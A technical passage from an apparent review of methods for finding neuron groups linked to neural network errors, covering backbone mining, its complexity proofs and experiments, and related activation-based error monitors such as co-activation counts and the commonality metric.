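The same technique works for backbones. The program would require R(i) ⊆ N(i, j) unless z(i, j) = 1, and it would limit both the sum of the z variables and the number of neurons that backbones share. In the example of the five failing dogs, ignoring F5 would make {a1, b1} and {a1, b2} available again.

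### Lowering the support until a backbone appears

Livanos and Davidson found even the relaxed program slow to solve, so they developed two algorithms based on pattern mining. Find Max Minsup searches for the highest minimum support at which a backbone exists:

1. Set the minimum support to 100% of the inputs in the concept.
2. Mine the groups of neurons that reach this support.
3. If a group is connected and includes every hidden layer, stop.
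4. Otherwise, lower the minimum support by one input and return to step 2.

On the four failing dogs, the algorithm immediately returns {a1, b1, b2}. The smaller groups {a1, b1} and {a1, b2} have the same support, so the integer program would also accept a smaller backbone. If F5 is included, only {b1} has 100% support, and it has no neuron in layer 1, so the algorithm lowers the minimum support to four of five inputs, which {a1, b1, b2} meets.

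Livanos and Davidson avoid a binary search, which would start near 50% and repeatedly halve the remaining range, because the time needed for pattern mining tends to grow exponentially as the minimum support falls. One attempt at a low support can take longer than many attempts at high supports.

The search always ends if every input activates a connected group that includes every layer. In the worst case, the algorithm lowers the minimum support to a single input and returns a group from that input.

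### Adding neurons with the F-score

Find Max Minsup leaves out patterns that are only slightly less frequent than the best one. In the example, a3 is active on three of the four failing inputs but is not in the result. F-score thresholding, the other algorithm, adds patterns in order of decreasing support and stops when an addition lowers the F-score, a measure of fit.

The F-score treats the backbone as a prediction of which cells in the table contain a 1. A true positive (TP) is an active neuron that is in the backbone, counted separately for each input. A false positive (FP) is an inactive neuron in the backbone, and a false negative (FN) is an active neuron outside it. The score is

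F = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The next table shows the calculation for the four failing inputs, without the weights described below.

| Backbone | TP | FP | FN | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a1, b1, b2} | 12 | 0 | 3 | 0.89 |
| {a1, a3, b1, b2} | 15 | 1 | 0 | 0.97 |
| all five neurons | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0.86 |

The algorithm adds a3 because doing so raises F from 0.89 to 0.97. It would not add a2, because that would reduce F to 0.86. The full method also gives each pattern a weight, equal to its support divided by the support that Find Max Minsup returned. The pattern with a3 would have a weight of 0.75.

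Adding a neuron that is active on a fraction m of the n failing inputs increases the numerator of F by 2mn and the denominator by n, so F rises exactly when m is greater than F/2. When F is 0.89, the neuron must be active on more than 44% of the failing inputs to raise it, regardless of how often it is active on passing inputs.

Both algorithms measure only frequency among the failing inputs and don't compare it with frequency among the passing inputs. They therefore keep b1 in the backbone even though every passing input activates it. Adding a3 makes the group a poorer sign of error, because all four failing inputs activate {a1, b1, b2} but only three of them also activate a3. No passing input activates every neuron in either group.

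The problem would be clearer if b2 were inactive on F4 in the table. Find Max Minsup would then stop at {a1, b1}, which is active on every failing input but also on half of the passing ones. The pair {a1, b2} would be more informative, because it would be active on three failing inputs and no passing ones. F-score thresholding would add a3 and b2, so the final backbone would include {a1, b2}, but nothing would distinguish that pair from the other neurons in the backbone.

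Livanos and Davidson introduce the contrast only after mining. They mine a separate backbone from correctly classified inputs and compare new inputs with both.

### Where the computational difficulty lies

Livanos and Davidson state that the strict problem is intractable. Their theorem is that it is NP-complete even with two concepts and at most three active neurons per input, and no one knows a fast general algorithm for any NP-complete problem. They published the proof separately from the paper, and it also appears in Livanos's doctoral dissertation, *Advances In Explainable Artificial Intelligence, Fair Machine Learning, And The Intersections Thereof* (2024).

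The proof starts from a logic puzzle called 3SAT. The puzzle has variables that can be true or false, and clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every clause. The proof turns the puzzle into a backbone problem in three steps:

1. Create two neurons for each variable, one for "true" and one for "false".
2. For each variable, add an input to concept 1 that activates both of its neurons.
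3. For each clause, add an input to concept 2 that activates the three neurons matching its conditions.

Concept 1's backbone must contain at least one neuron from each variable's pair. Since the backbones cannot overlap, concept 2's backbone contains at most one neuron from each pair, so it never makes a variable both true and false. If it also contains at least one neuron from every clause, it gives a solution to the puzzle.

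This argument requires a backbone to contain at least one of the neurons that each input activates. The printed constraint instead requires each input to activate every neuron in the backbone. If the puzzle has two or more variables, the inputs in concept 1 have no active neuron in common, so the printed problem has no solution, whatever the clauses are. An algorithm could establish this immediately, so the proof does not show that the printed problem is hard.

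Davidson and colleagues used the same "at least one" condition for hashtags. Their intractability theorem has almost the same wording, with clusters in place of concepts and tags in place of neurons.

With dense layers, the problem as printed is easy to solve. For each layer, a program can list the neurons that all of a concept's inputs activate, then assign each concept a neuron from its list without using any neuron twice. This is a matching problem, like assigning workers to jobs they are qualified to do, and it has well-known fast algorithms. In layer 2 of the example, the failures can use b1 or b2 but the successes can use only b1, so the failures must use b2. In layer 1, the successes activate no neuron in common, so there is no solution. Connectivity could make the problem harder in a network with many zero weights, because the choice in one layer would limit the choice in the next.

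Finding the most frequent backbone, as Find Max Minsup does, can be hard for another reason. *Maximum subset intersection* (2011) studies the problem of choosing one set from each of several families so that the chosen sets have as many elements in common as possible. In a dense network, each layer is a family, and each neuron corresponds to the set of inputs that activate it. The common elements are then the inputs that activate all the chosen neurons. The paper proves that, unless every NP-complete problem has a fast algorithm, no fast algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the best one, for any ε above zero.

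This difficulty grows with the number of layers, but the networks that Livanos and Davidson tested have few. The two mined layers of the birdsong network give 256 × 32 = 8,192 ways to choose one neuron from each. Their face network has five hidden layers of 80, 60, 40, 30 and 20 neurons, giving about 115 million combinations. A computer could check every combination in either network, which would guarantee finding the highest support.

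### What the optimality theorem guarantees

A further theorem states that the algorithms' result is Pareto optimal in size, coverage and overlap with other backbones, meaning that no alternative is better on one of these measures without being worse on another.

This guarantee is weak even when it holds, because a tiny backbone that covers few inputs and a large one that covers nearly all of them can both be Pareto optimal. Livanos acknowledges that the theorem does not determine where between such extremes the result will fall, and adds an optional setting for the minimum proportion of inputs to cover.

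The theorem also depends on what coverage means. If an input counts as covered only when it activates the whole backbone, the example contradicts the theorem. The final backbone, {a1, a3, b1, b2}, has four neurons and covers three failing inputs. The pair {a1, b2} has two neurons and covers all four failing inputs. Because the pair is a subset of the final backbone, it cannot overlap more with any other backbone than the final backbone does.

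The proof assumes that removing a frequent neuron always reduces coverage. That is true if coverage means the share of the table's ones that fall in the backbone's columns. Removing b1 from {a1, b1, b2} lowers this share from 12 of 15 to 8 of 15, even though every failing input still activates the remaining pair.

Stopping when the F-score first falls does not guarantee the highest possible F-score, contrary to another step of the proof. That step would be correct if the algorithm added single neurons from the most to the least frequent. But the algorithm adds them according to the support of a connected pattern that includes every layer, and a neuron can be active much more often than any such pattern containing it. The algorithm can therefore stop before it reaches a neuron that would have raised the score.

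### Comparison with integer programming

Livanos and Davidson compared mining with a relaxed integer program on two kinds of network. One was their reconstruction of Bulbul, a winning entry in a challenge to detect birds in sound recordings. It takes a spectrogram, an image of how the frequencies in a recording change over time, and decides whether a bird is present. They trained ten versions on different portions of the data and mined the network's two fully connected layers, which have 288 neurons in total.

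The other network identifies 12 people from photographs in the Labeled Faces in the Wild collection. An existing network, FaceNet, converts each photograph into a list of numbers, which the mined network uses to choose a person. The mined network has 230 neurons across five hidden layers. Livanos and Davidson trained five versions and expected this to be their hardest case, because the network was not very accurate and had little data. The number of photographs per person ranged from 53 to over 500.

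This comparison uses a looser definition of coverage, in which an input is covered if it activates some connected group within the backbone that includes a neuron from every layer. In a dense network, this requires only one active backbone neuron per layer. Adding neurons to the backbone can therefore increase coverage but not reduce it, the opposite of what happens under the complete coverage constraint. In the example, {a1, a3, b1, b2} covers all four failing inputs, but it also covers P1 to P3, which activate a1 and b1. With a single hidden layer, this definition is the same as the "at least one" condition in the intractability proof.

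Overlap is the number of neurons that backbones share, divided by their size.

| | Birdsong, mining | Birdsong, integer program | Faces, mining | Faces, integer program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | nearly 100% | 60% | 64.5% | 72% |
| Overlap | about 3% | 30% | 51% | 55% |
| Running time | 12 minutes | 24 hours | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |

On birdsong, the first pattern covered 80% of the inputs, and 14 more brought coverage close to 100% with almost no increase in overlap. On faces, coverage started at 31.1% and roughly doubled as the algorithm added five patterns.

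The birdsong result favours mining on every measure, but the comparison has weaknesses. Livanos and Davidson loosened the integer program until it returned a solution within 24 hours, so its running time depends on the limit they chose. The program also minimises size, so covering more inputs than its constraints require does not improve its objective. Its 60% coverage may mainly reflect how far they loosened those constraints. Checking all 8,192 pairs of neurons would have been a useful additional baseline.

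On faces, the integer program covered more inputs and still finished in half an hour. Mining was three times as fast and produced slightly less overlap. Even so, an overlap of 51% means that the backbones for different people shared about half of their neurons, so they poorly describe what is specific to each person.

Some overlap is unavoidable if the method also treats mistakes as separate concepts. Each of the 12 people would then have one backbone for correct answers and one for mistakes, making 24 in total. Each backbone needs a neuron in every hidden layer, but the last hidden layer has only 20 neurons.

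The figures also appear to describe correctly classified inputs. Livanos and Davidson mark a backbone from misclassified inputs with a minus sign and leave one from correctly classified inputs unsigned, and the results of this comparison have no signs. Misclassified inputs may have less in common, since a network can misclassify two photographs for different reasons, so high coverage of correctly classified inputs does not guarantee high coverage of misclassified ones.

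### Larger networks

Livanos later used the method to look for neurons associated with unfair predictions, in a network with hidden layers of 256 and 128 neurons. This appears to be the largest network in which anyone has mined backbones. In one experiment, mining after every epoch (one pass through the training data) added an average of six minutes to each epoch, although the training itself took less than a second.

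Livanos gives the running time as O(k × n²), for k neurons and n inputs, so doubling the number of inputs would roughly quadruple it. This is hard to reconcile with the assumption, used in the argument against binary search, that the running time can grow exponentially as the minimum support falls.

Searching for pairs takes much less computation than searching for groups of every size. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes a method for networks that learn to choose actions. It links neurons according to how strongly their activations are correlated, builds a separate graph for each label, and looks for communities of closely linked neurons. Using "right" and "wrong" as the labels would allow a comparison like the one in the example, but links between pairs would not show whether three neurons were all active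 on the same input.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) applied a related approach to the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They searched about 430,000 neurons (14,336 in each of 30 of its layers) for groups that support ordinary behaviours, such as choosing "is" or "are" after "there". They did not look for errors.

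For each of ten million prompts, Shilov and colleagues selected the five neurons in each layer with the greatest estimated effect on the model's most likely next word. The estimate is the absolute value of the neuron's activation multiplied by the derivative of the word's log probability with respect to that activation. Unlike the influence formula, this measures a neuron's effect on a particular answer. They then counted how often each pair of neurons was selected together, linked the pairs that appeared together much more often than expected, and divided the graph into communities of up to 128 neurons.

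The adjustment for expected frequency would remove b1 from the example. Neuron a1 is active on seven of the ten inputs and b1 on all ten, so the number of inputs on which both are active is seven, exactly as expected by chance. But the adjustment would also discard {a1, b2}. Each is active on seven inputs, so they would be active together on 4.9 inputs on average by chance, but they are active together on only four. To find the pair behind the errors, a search would have to count failing and passing inputs separately.

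Shilov and colleagues tested their communities by ablation on another ten million prompts. One community, made up of six neurons in six layers, makes the model favour words after "an" that begin with a vowel. Removing these neurons greatly changed most predictions, while removing six random ones had almost no effect. The predictions barely changed when the researchers kept the six neurons and four that are active on many prompts, and removed all the other neurons of this kind in those layers.

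Communities passed such tests for at least one layer on 10.3% of the prompts, for at least four layers on 8.7%, and for at least twelve on 3.3%. Most communities also spanned only a few layers, often two or three, so the backbone method would have excluded them because it requires a group to include every hidden layer.

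## Flagging, correcting and picturing errors with mined subgraphs

Livanos and Davidson mined backbones from a network's right and wrong answers on training data, then used them to check its answers on separate test data. The experiment therefore tests whether the backbones predict errors on new inputs.

### The two-question test

For each new input, Livanos and Davidson record the network's label and the active neurons, then ask:

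1. Does this activity look like a typical correct prediction of this label?
2. If not, does it look like a typical mistake with this label?

They flag the answer as an error if the first reply is no and the second is yes. Otherwise they accept it.

Livanos's dissertation uses Jaccard similarity to decide what an input "looks like". This is the number of neurons that two groups share divided by the number that belong to at least one of them. For the first question, the procedure compares the input's active neurons with every label's correct-prediction backbone. The answer is yes if the closest match belongs to the label that the network gave. The second question works the same way but uses backbones mined from mistakes, so the one for "cat" comes from inputs that the network wrongly labelled "cat".

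Suppose a new photograph activates a1, b1 and b2, and the example network labels it "cat". The second and third backbones below come from the ten earlier photographs. The other two are invented because none of the ten showed a cat.

| Backbone | Neurons | Shared with the photograph | In at least one | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct "cat" | a3, b1 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Correct "dog" | a1, b1 | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
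| Wrong "cat" | a1, b1, b2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Wrong "dog" | a3, b2 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |

The photograph is closer to the correct "dog" backbone than to the correct "cat" backbone, so it does not look like a typical correct "cat". It is also closer to the wrong "cat" backbone than to the wrong "dog" backbone, so the test flags the answer.

With only two labels, both questions amount to asking which label is true. Every photograph wrongly labelled "cat" shows a dog, so similarity to the wrong "cat" backbone is evidence that the photograph shows a dog. The test changes the network's label when both comparisons point to the other label.

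The test never compares a correct backbone directly with a mistake backbone. Livanos later tried both designs on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, to find and reverse unfair predictions. A group counted as unfairly treated if its false positive rate differed from the overall rate. The two-question version reduced racial unfairness by 76% and raised the network's error rate by less than 1% of its original value. The direct comparison, which relabelled a prediction whenever its activity looked more like an unfair prediction than a fair one, reduced racial unfairness by 92% but raised the error rate by 28%.

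### Choosing a replacement answer

With two labels, correcting a flagged answer means switching to the other label. With more labels, Livanos and Davidson mine a separate backbone for each confusion (all the inputs of class x that the network labels y). When the test flags an answer y, the confusion backbones for y indicate which x to use instead.

This requires many backbones and leaves little data for each. The face network distinguishes 12 people, so there are 12 × 11 = 132 possible confusions. The fewest photographs of any person in the collection is 53. At the network's error rate of 40%, that person would have about 21 errors, or roughly two for each of the 11 wrong names, so each backbone would describe little more than what two photographs happen to share.

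### Results on birdsong and faces

Livanos and Davidson first used the correct-prediction backbones on their own as a classifier, giving each input the label of the most similar backbone. The median accuracy was 78.5% on birdsong, compared with 85.2% for the networks, and 45% on faces, compared with 60%. Guessing among the 12 people in the face task would give about 8%. The backbones were also right on some inputs that the networks got wrong, which prompted the idea of combining the two.

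On birdsong, the combined system flagged nearly two-thirds of the errors and 5% of the correct answers. Switching the flagged answers raised median accuracy from 85.2% to 91.3%. Accuracy rose in all ten versions of the network, by 5 to 7.3 points.

On faces, the system flagged 21.4% of the errors and 12.1% of the correct answers. The confusion backbones could correct 33% of mispredictions, but applying the corrections would have lowered average accuracy.

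Livanos and Davidson report these results as percentages. The counts below are a separate calculation that applies those percentages to 1,000 inputs, assuming the 33% refers to flagged errors.

| Per 1,000 inputs | Birdsong | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 852 | 600 |
| Wrong before | 148 | 400 |
| Errors flagged | 98 | 86 |
| Errors fixed | 98 | 28 |
| Correct answers flagged, and so broken | 43 | 73 |
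| Correct after | 907 | 555 |

The calculated birdsong total is 90.7%, below the reported 91.3%, probably because the calculation uses rounded inputs and the reported accuracies are medians. For faces, the calculation agrees with the statement that correction would do harm. Even if every flagged error were given the right name, the gain would be only 13 photographs in 1,000.

### When correction helps

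Let a be the network's accuracy, t the share of errors that the test flags, f the share of correct answers that it flags, and c the share of flagged errors that receive the right replacement. Correction fixes (1 − a)tc of all inputs and breaks af of them, so it raises accuracy exactly when

tc / f > a / (1 − a).

On birdsong, c is 1 because there is only one other label. The left side is about 13 and the right side is 5.8, so correction helps. On faces, the left side is 0.58 and the right side is 1.5, so correction hurts. To break even with the same flags, the face system would need about 85% of its replacements to be right.

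The right side grows quickly as the network improves. With the birdsong system's values of t and f, correction would stop helping once the network's accuracy passed about 93%, because it would then break more correct answers than it fixed wrong ones. Livanos and Davidson suggest that their method works best on accurate networks and on tasks with two labels, and say they cannot tell which factor matters more. Judging by the formula, having two labels probably matters more, unless greater accuracy also makes the flags more reliable.

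Flagging can still be useful when correction is not. If the face system withheld its flagged answers, accuracy on the remaining 841 photographs would be about 63%, up from 60%. For birdsong, accuracy on the remaining 859 recordings would be about 94%.

Shakarian, Simari and Bastian (2025), in *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI*, prove a general version of this result for rules that detect and correct a model's errors. Removing some of a model's predictions of a class raises its precision on that class if and only if the removed predictions have a higher error rate than all its predictions of that class. In the face calculation, 54% of flagged answers are wrong, compared with 40% of all answers, so the flags meet this condition for the network as a whole.

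Relabelling has to meet a stricter condition than flagging. Shakarian and colleagues show that moving inputs into a new class raises that class's precision only if the new label is right more often for those inputs than for the inputs already there. They describe a model that cannot tell certain inputs apart and gives them all the most likely label. That label may be wrong unusually often, so the inputs are worth flagging, but every other label is even less likely to be right. The face results fit this description. Of the 159 flagged photographs, the original name is right for 73 and the replacement for 28.

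### What the birdsong improvement proves

The improvement is good evidence that the backbones predict errors, but it doesn't show that their neurons cause them, because the correction happens after the network has finished running and doesn't change any activations.

The results allow a rough estimate of what the mistake backbones contribute. With two labels, the first question gives the same verdicts as the backbone classifier, which is right on about 785 inputs in 1,000. To catch 98 of the network's errors, the classifier must disagree with the network on at least those 98 inputs. Since it is right on only about 785 inputs overall, it must also disagree with at least 165 of the network's 852 correct answers. The full test flags only 43 correct answers, so the second question removes at least 122 false alarms. If the median figures describe a typical network, backbones mined from mistakes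 contain useful information that backbones mined from correct answers lack.

Simpler methods might do as well, but Livanos and Davidson compared the combined system only with the unaided network and with the backbones alone. The usual baseline is the network's own confidence, the highest probability it assigns to any label. According to *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025), confidence remained the best score for detecting errors in a 2023 benchmark that covered a wide range of datasets and networks. Livanos and Davidson could also have tested SelfChecker, from *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2021). It compares the features in a network's internal layers with those typical of each class, raises an alarm when they conflict with the network's answer, and suggests an alternative.

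Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, show how hard it is to improve on confidence as an error detector. They tested detectors on five image classifiers, using altered or unusual photographs. One measure of a detector is the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random error, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For one of the classifiers, confidence scored 0.854. TrustScore, which compares an input's features with those of training examples from each class, scored 0.826. The best method, which combined confidence with a measure of how unusual the features were for the predicted class, scored 0.855. On the classifier with the least reliable confidence, the same combination scored 0.841, compared with 0.832 for confidence alone.

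Shin and Kim also found that comparing features with those of the predicted class instead of the whole training set improved a detector by 5.6 points when used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when combined with confidence. The confidence score already contained most of the information the comparison provided. Backbones might overlap with confidence in the same way, though Shin and Kim looked only at the layer before the output and did not test groups of neurons across layers.

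For a detector with only yes-or-no output, the same measure equals (1 + t − f) / 2, which is about 0.81 for the birdsong flags and 0.55 for the face flags. The tasks differ too much to compare these values directly with Shin and Kim's scores, but 0.55 is weak regardless.

About 70% of the flagged birdsong answers were wrong. A network with two labels picks the one it rates as at least 50% likely, so if its probabilities are accurate, any set of answers chosen by confidence alone will be right at least half the time, and switching them cannot help. Either the backbones carried information missing from the output, or the probabilities were inaccurate. The second possibility is realistic because the recordings came from several sources with different proportions of birds. In that case, changing the probability required for the answer "bird" might have produced some of the same gain. A small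 classifier trained on the same 288 neurons would be another important baseline, since it could show whether mining connected groups adds anything.

Livanos came closer to a causal test in the COMPAS work by removing the neurons in the unfair backbones from a trained network. Unfairness fell by 61% for gender and 81% for race, while the error rate rose by 16% of its original value. But Livanos did not compare this with removing the same number of random neurons, so it remains unclear how much the choice of neurons mattered.

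### Picturing a whole subgraph

Livanos and Davidson also generated images to show what a backbone responds to. Feature visualisation normally uses derivatives to find an image that excites one neuron, but they considered this difficult for a group spread over several layers. They used particle swarm optimisation instead, which needs no derivatives. It starts with many candidate images and repeatedly moves each one towards its own best version so far and the best image found by any candidate.

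The best image is the one whose normalised activations are closest to a target pattern, in which the backbone's neurons are on and all others are off. In the example network, with neurons ordered a1, a2, a3, b1, b2, the target for {a1, b2} is (1, 0, 0, 0, 1). An image that activates a1, b1 and b2 is at distance 1 from this target, and one that activates all five neurons is at distance √3, or about 1.73. The search therefore favours images that excite the group and little else, whereas ordinary feature visualisation does not penalise exciting other neurons.

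They applied this to a network that reads MNIST digits. To get clearer pictures, they let the search change only the top 40% of pixels found in each class, or about 314 of the 784 pixels in each image. The resulting pictures resembled the digits. Among the subgraphs of the backbone for 5, one produced mainly the tail of the digit, another the head and another the middle.

The pixel restriction makes these pictures less convincing as evidence. The pixels most common in images of a 5 already form a blurred 5, so even a random group of neurons might produce something similar. Running the search on random groups of neurons, restricted to the same pixels, would show how much of the shape comes from the backbone, but Livanos and Davidson report no such control.

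The pictures also don't show errors. The MNIST backbones came from correct predictions, and Livanos and Davidson made no pictures for the experiments on flagging errors, which used sound recordings and lists of numbers derived from faces.

### NeuroInspect

*NeuroInspect* describes a tool that does produce pictures for errors, although it works with single neurons in the layer before the output. For each misclassified image, it looks for the smallest change to that layer's activations that would give the right answer. If z is the list of class scores, W the weights of the output layer and y the correct label, it chooses the change ω that minimises

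L(z + Wω, y) + 0.1‖ω‖₁ + 0.01‖ω‖₂.

L is the usual training loss, which is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability. The term with ‖ω‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the changes, keeps most of the changes at zero. A positive entry in ω means the neuron was not active enough for the correct label, and a negative entry means it was too active.

The formula depends on the image only through its class scores, so two images with the same scores and correct label produce the same ω, even if they activate different neurons. The ranking therefore identifies neurons that could easily be used to change the answer, but those may not be the neurons that caused the error. In the earlier example of a dog that scores 1.0 for "dog" and 1.2 for "cat", a neuron with a large weight towards "dog" would rank highly regardless of what raised the score for "cat".

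To picture a top-ranked neuron, the tool searches for an image that excites both the neuron and a chosen class. It uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, to keep the image close to a description of that class. In a survey, eight computer-vision practitioners chose these pictures as the easiest to understand 80% of the time, and ordinary feature visualisations 4% of the time. Among 20 members of the public, the figures were 43% and 17%. The survey did not test whether the pictures helped anyone identify the cause of an error.

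A user who decides that a neuron represents something irrelevant, such as a watermark, can retrain the output layer to rely on it less. The retraining adds a penalty based on how much the probability of the chosen class would change if the neuron were set to zero. Switching the neuron off instead would affect every class that uses it.

The researchers tested this on networks with planted flaws. In one case, every training photograph of a dog included a chair, but the test photographs of dogs did not. Editing raised accuracy in all five cases, by 3 to 23 points, while a simpler penalty on the neuron's contribution lowered it in three of them. The researchers also used a separate method to check how often the planted object still ranked among the top three reasons for a mistake. This rate fell from 82% to 4% for chairs, but only from 94% to 89% for sand in photographs of birds. Accuracy in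 the sand case still rose by 19 points, so much of that gain may have had another cause.

On two ordinary datasets, the researchers looked at pictures of the 30 top-ranked neurons and picked three to edit for the class with the lowest accuracy.

| | Worst class, before | Worst class, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 33.3% | 58.3% | 84.7% | 84.3% |
| Food101 | 43.2% | 58.0% | 82.7% | 82.2% |

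On Food101, giving the worst class more weight in training raised its accuracy to 53.6% and slightly improved the average. Extra weight did not help the worst class in Flowers102. The Flowers102 percentages match 4 and 7 correct answers out of 12, so the improvement there may be only three photographs. The comparisons did not include editing three random neurons, which would have shown whether the ranking and the pictures helped the researchers choose the right neurons.

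## Learning normal activation patterns and treating departures as signs of error

Mining errors requires many errors with something in common, and an accurate network may not make enough of them. Correct answers are more plentiful, so an alternative is to record which neurons are normally active together and treat an unusual combination as a warning. Livanos and Davidson's backbones of correct predictions partly serve this purpose, and the repair tool NNrepair also starts from patterns of correct behaviour.

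In the example network, no correctly labelled dog activates both a1 and b2, so a monitor built only from P1 to P6 could flag F1 to F4 without any examples of errors. But it would also flag a photograph that activates a2 and a3 together, even if the network labelled it correctly, because none of P1 to P6 activates both. The monitor doesn't distinguish harmful combinations from harmless ones or sort its alarms into recurring kinds of error, so someone would still have to search the flagged inputs for an error sub-network.

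The strategy suits networks whose errors are few or varied, especially if they come from unfamiliar inputs. It is less suited to ordinary inputs that activate the usual neurons but could fit either of two similar labels.

### Rare pairs of active neurons

Myllyaho, Nurminen and Mikkonen (2022), in *Node co-activations as a means of error detection*, record how often each pair of neurons is active together on the training data. For neurons n and m, the co-activation rate is

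rate(n, m) = (inputs that activate both n and m) / (inputs that activate n).

The rate depends on the order of the two neurons. Among the six passing dogs, a3 is active only on P3, where a1 is also active, so rate(a3, a1) is 100%. Neuron a1 is active on three of the dogs, and a3 is active on only one of those, so rate(a1, a3) is 33%. For a1 and b2, the rate is zero in both directions.

To check a new input, the method takes every ordered pair of neurons that the input activates and counts those with a rate below 5%, 1% or 0.1%. A high count means the activity is unusual. The neurons in a pair can be in any layers and need not be connected.

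Myllyaho and colleagues trained four networks on Fashion-MNIST, leaving out one class of clothing each time. The 10,000 test images included 1,000 from the missing class, so they could study both ordinary misclassifications and images of an unknown kind. They did not test damaged neurons or weights. The table shows the average number of rare pairs per image in the three convolutional networks, using the 5% threshold and counting any output above zero as active.

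| Missing class | Correct | Misclassified | Missing class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle boots, 10 outputs | 39,026 | 40,490 | 115,803 |
| Ankle boots, 9 outputs | 26,221 | 28,799 | 77,398 |
| Shirts, 10 outputs | 38,167 | 33,424 | 42,831 |

The number of rare pairs clearly distinguished ankle boots, but not misclassified images. In the network trained without shirts, misclassified images had fewer rare pairs on average than correctly classified ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. Shirts stood out much less than ankle boots, perhaps because they resemble the T-shirts, pullovers and coats in the training data. Counts also varied greatly between images. The first network correctly classified the image with its highest count, 739,477 rare pairs.

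The paper gives counts for each group of images but no detection or false alarm rates. These rates are easy to calculate for its fourth network, which has hidden layers of 64 and 128 neurons, because no image produced more than one rare pair at these thresholds. Flagging every image with a rare pair would catch 27 of the 1,040 misclassified images (2.6%) and 42 of the 1,000 ankle boots (4.2%). It would also raise false alarms on 131 of the 7,960 correctly classified images (1.6%). The difference between misclassified and correctly classified images was again not statistically significant.

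A possible weakness is that the researchers calculated the rates from all the training images, including those the network got wrong, which they point out could make a harmful combination look normal. In the example, adding the four failures to the six passing inputs raises rate(a1, b2) from zero to 57%, so the monitor would no longer flag the pair. The more often an error recurs in the training data, the more normal it looks. Using only passing inputs would avoid this problem.

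Myllyaho and colleagues consider the method promising for detecting drift, a gradual change in the incoming data, because a monitor can average the counts over many inputs. They consider it much less promising for catching individual errors.

A small difference in averages also limits a more recent method. In *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, Arunan (2026) measured how much the frequency content of a network's activations changes from layer to layer. The change was on average 1.9% larger on errors than on correct answers, and the two distributions overlapped almost completely. A detector using this and other features scored 0.91, 0.50 and 0.96 in three training runs, where 0.5 is chance. The network's confidence scored only 0.505 in the same test, far below what Shin and Kim found on other classifiers, so the test may be unusual.

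### The commonality metric

Paterson, Calinescu and Picardi (2021), in *Detection and Mitigation of Rare Subclasses in Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, use a simpler measure of normal activity. For each neuron i in the layer before the output, they count the training inputs of each class that activate it. If the network assigns a new input x to a class, and cᵢ is neuron i's count for that class, then

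score(x) = (sum of cᵢ over the neurons that x activates) / (sum of cᵢ over all neurons).

Suppose the layer has three neurons, active on 90, 60 and 10 of the training cats. A new photograph that the network labels "cat" scores (90 + 60)/160, or 0.94, if it activates only the first two neurons, and 10/160, or 0.06, if it activates only the third.

Activating another neuron can never lower the score. A photograph that activates all three neurons scores 1, even if no training photograph of a cat activated all three. The metric therefore detects when usual neurons are missing, but it cannot detect an unusual combination of common neurons, such as {a1, b2}.

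The method flags a score below Q₁ − 1.5(Q₃ − Q₁), where Q₁ and Q₃ are the lower and upper quartiles of the scores. Paterson and colleagues tested it on MNIST digits and on photographs of cats and dogs. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from their counts.

| Images | Overall error rate | Flagged answers that were wrong | Errors flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
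| Digits | 0.9% | 40 of 356 (11%) | 46% | 3.2% |
| Cats and dogs, test set | 10.5% | 39 of 190 (21%) | 7% | 3.4% |
| Cats and dogs, new images | about 10.5% | 42 of 247 (17%) | about 6% | about 3.3% |

For the last row, the researchers applied the threshold to 6,934 new images and checked only the flagged ones by hand, so the calculation assumes that the new images have the same error rate as the test set. The second row uses their reported error rate of 20.5%, but elsewhere they count 33 errors among the same 190 images, which would be 17%.

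On digits, the metric catches nearly half the errors while flagging less than 4% of the images. On cats and dogs, it misses more than 90% of the errors. In every test, most flagged answers are correct, so switching them to the other label on cats and dogs would create more errors than it fixed. The researchers suggest sending flagged inputs to a person or to a classifier that uses more computation.

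The cats also show that looking for unusual activity can reveal more than looking at errors. The researchers showed nine small groups of volunteers the 25 cats with the lowest scores and the 25 with the highest. Six groups noticed that the low-scoring cats were light in colour. Less than 10% of the training cats were light-coloured. In a random sample of 25 misclassified cats, light-coloured ones did not dominate, and the researchers found no other obvious common feature.

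They then added 705 pictures of light-coloured cats to the training data and trained a new network. It made 484 errors on the test set, down from 526. Nearly all the improvement was on dogs, where errors fell from 302 to 262, while errors on cats fell only from 224 to 222. Among the low-scoring cats, the new network corrected nine of 19 errors and introduced two. There was no comparison network trained with 705 extra pictures of ordinary cats, so it is hard to tell how much the choice of pictures mattered.

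### Rules that link groups of neurons

A monitor can also learn rules for right and wrong answers together. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) trains a decision tree on the activations in one layer and turns its branches into rules. In a network that recognises digits, one rule for correctly recognised 2s specifies which of 15 neurons must be active and which inactive. On test data, 95% of the images that satisfied this rule were correctly recognised 2s, but it covered only 18% of all correctly recognised 2s. A rule for errors, which 54 misclassified training images satisfied, had a precision of 80% and a recall of 30% on test data. Those 54 images were about half of the network's errors on the training data, so in this example roughly a hundred errors were enough to learn a useful rule.

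In *What's in the Box?*, Fischer, Oláh and Vreeken (2021) look for rules between layers. A rule X → Y means that when the neurons in group X are active, those in group Y usually are too. Their algorithm, ExplaiNN, starts with the class labels and works backwards through the layers. In the example, b2 → a2 is one such rule for the passing inputs, since every one that activates b2 also activates a2. All four failing inputs break it because they activate b2 without a2.

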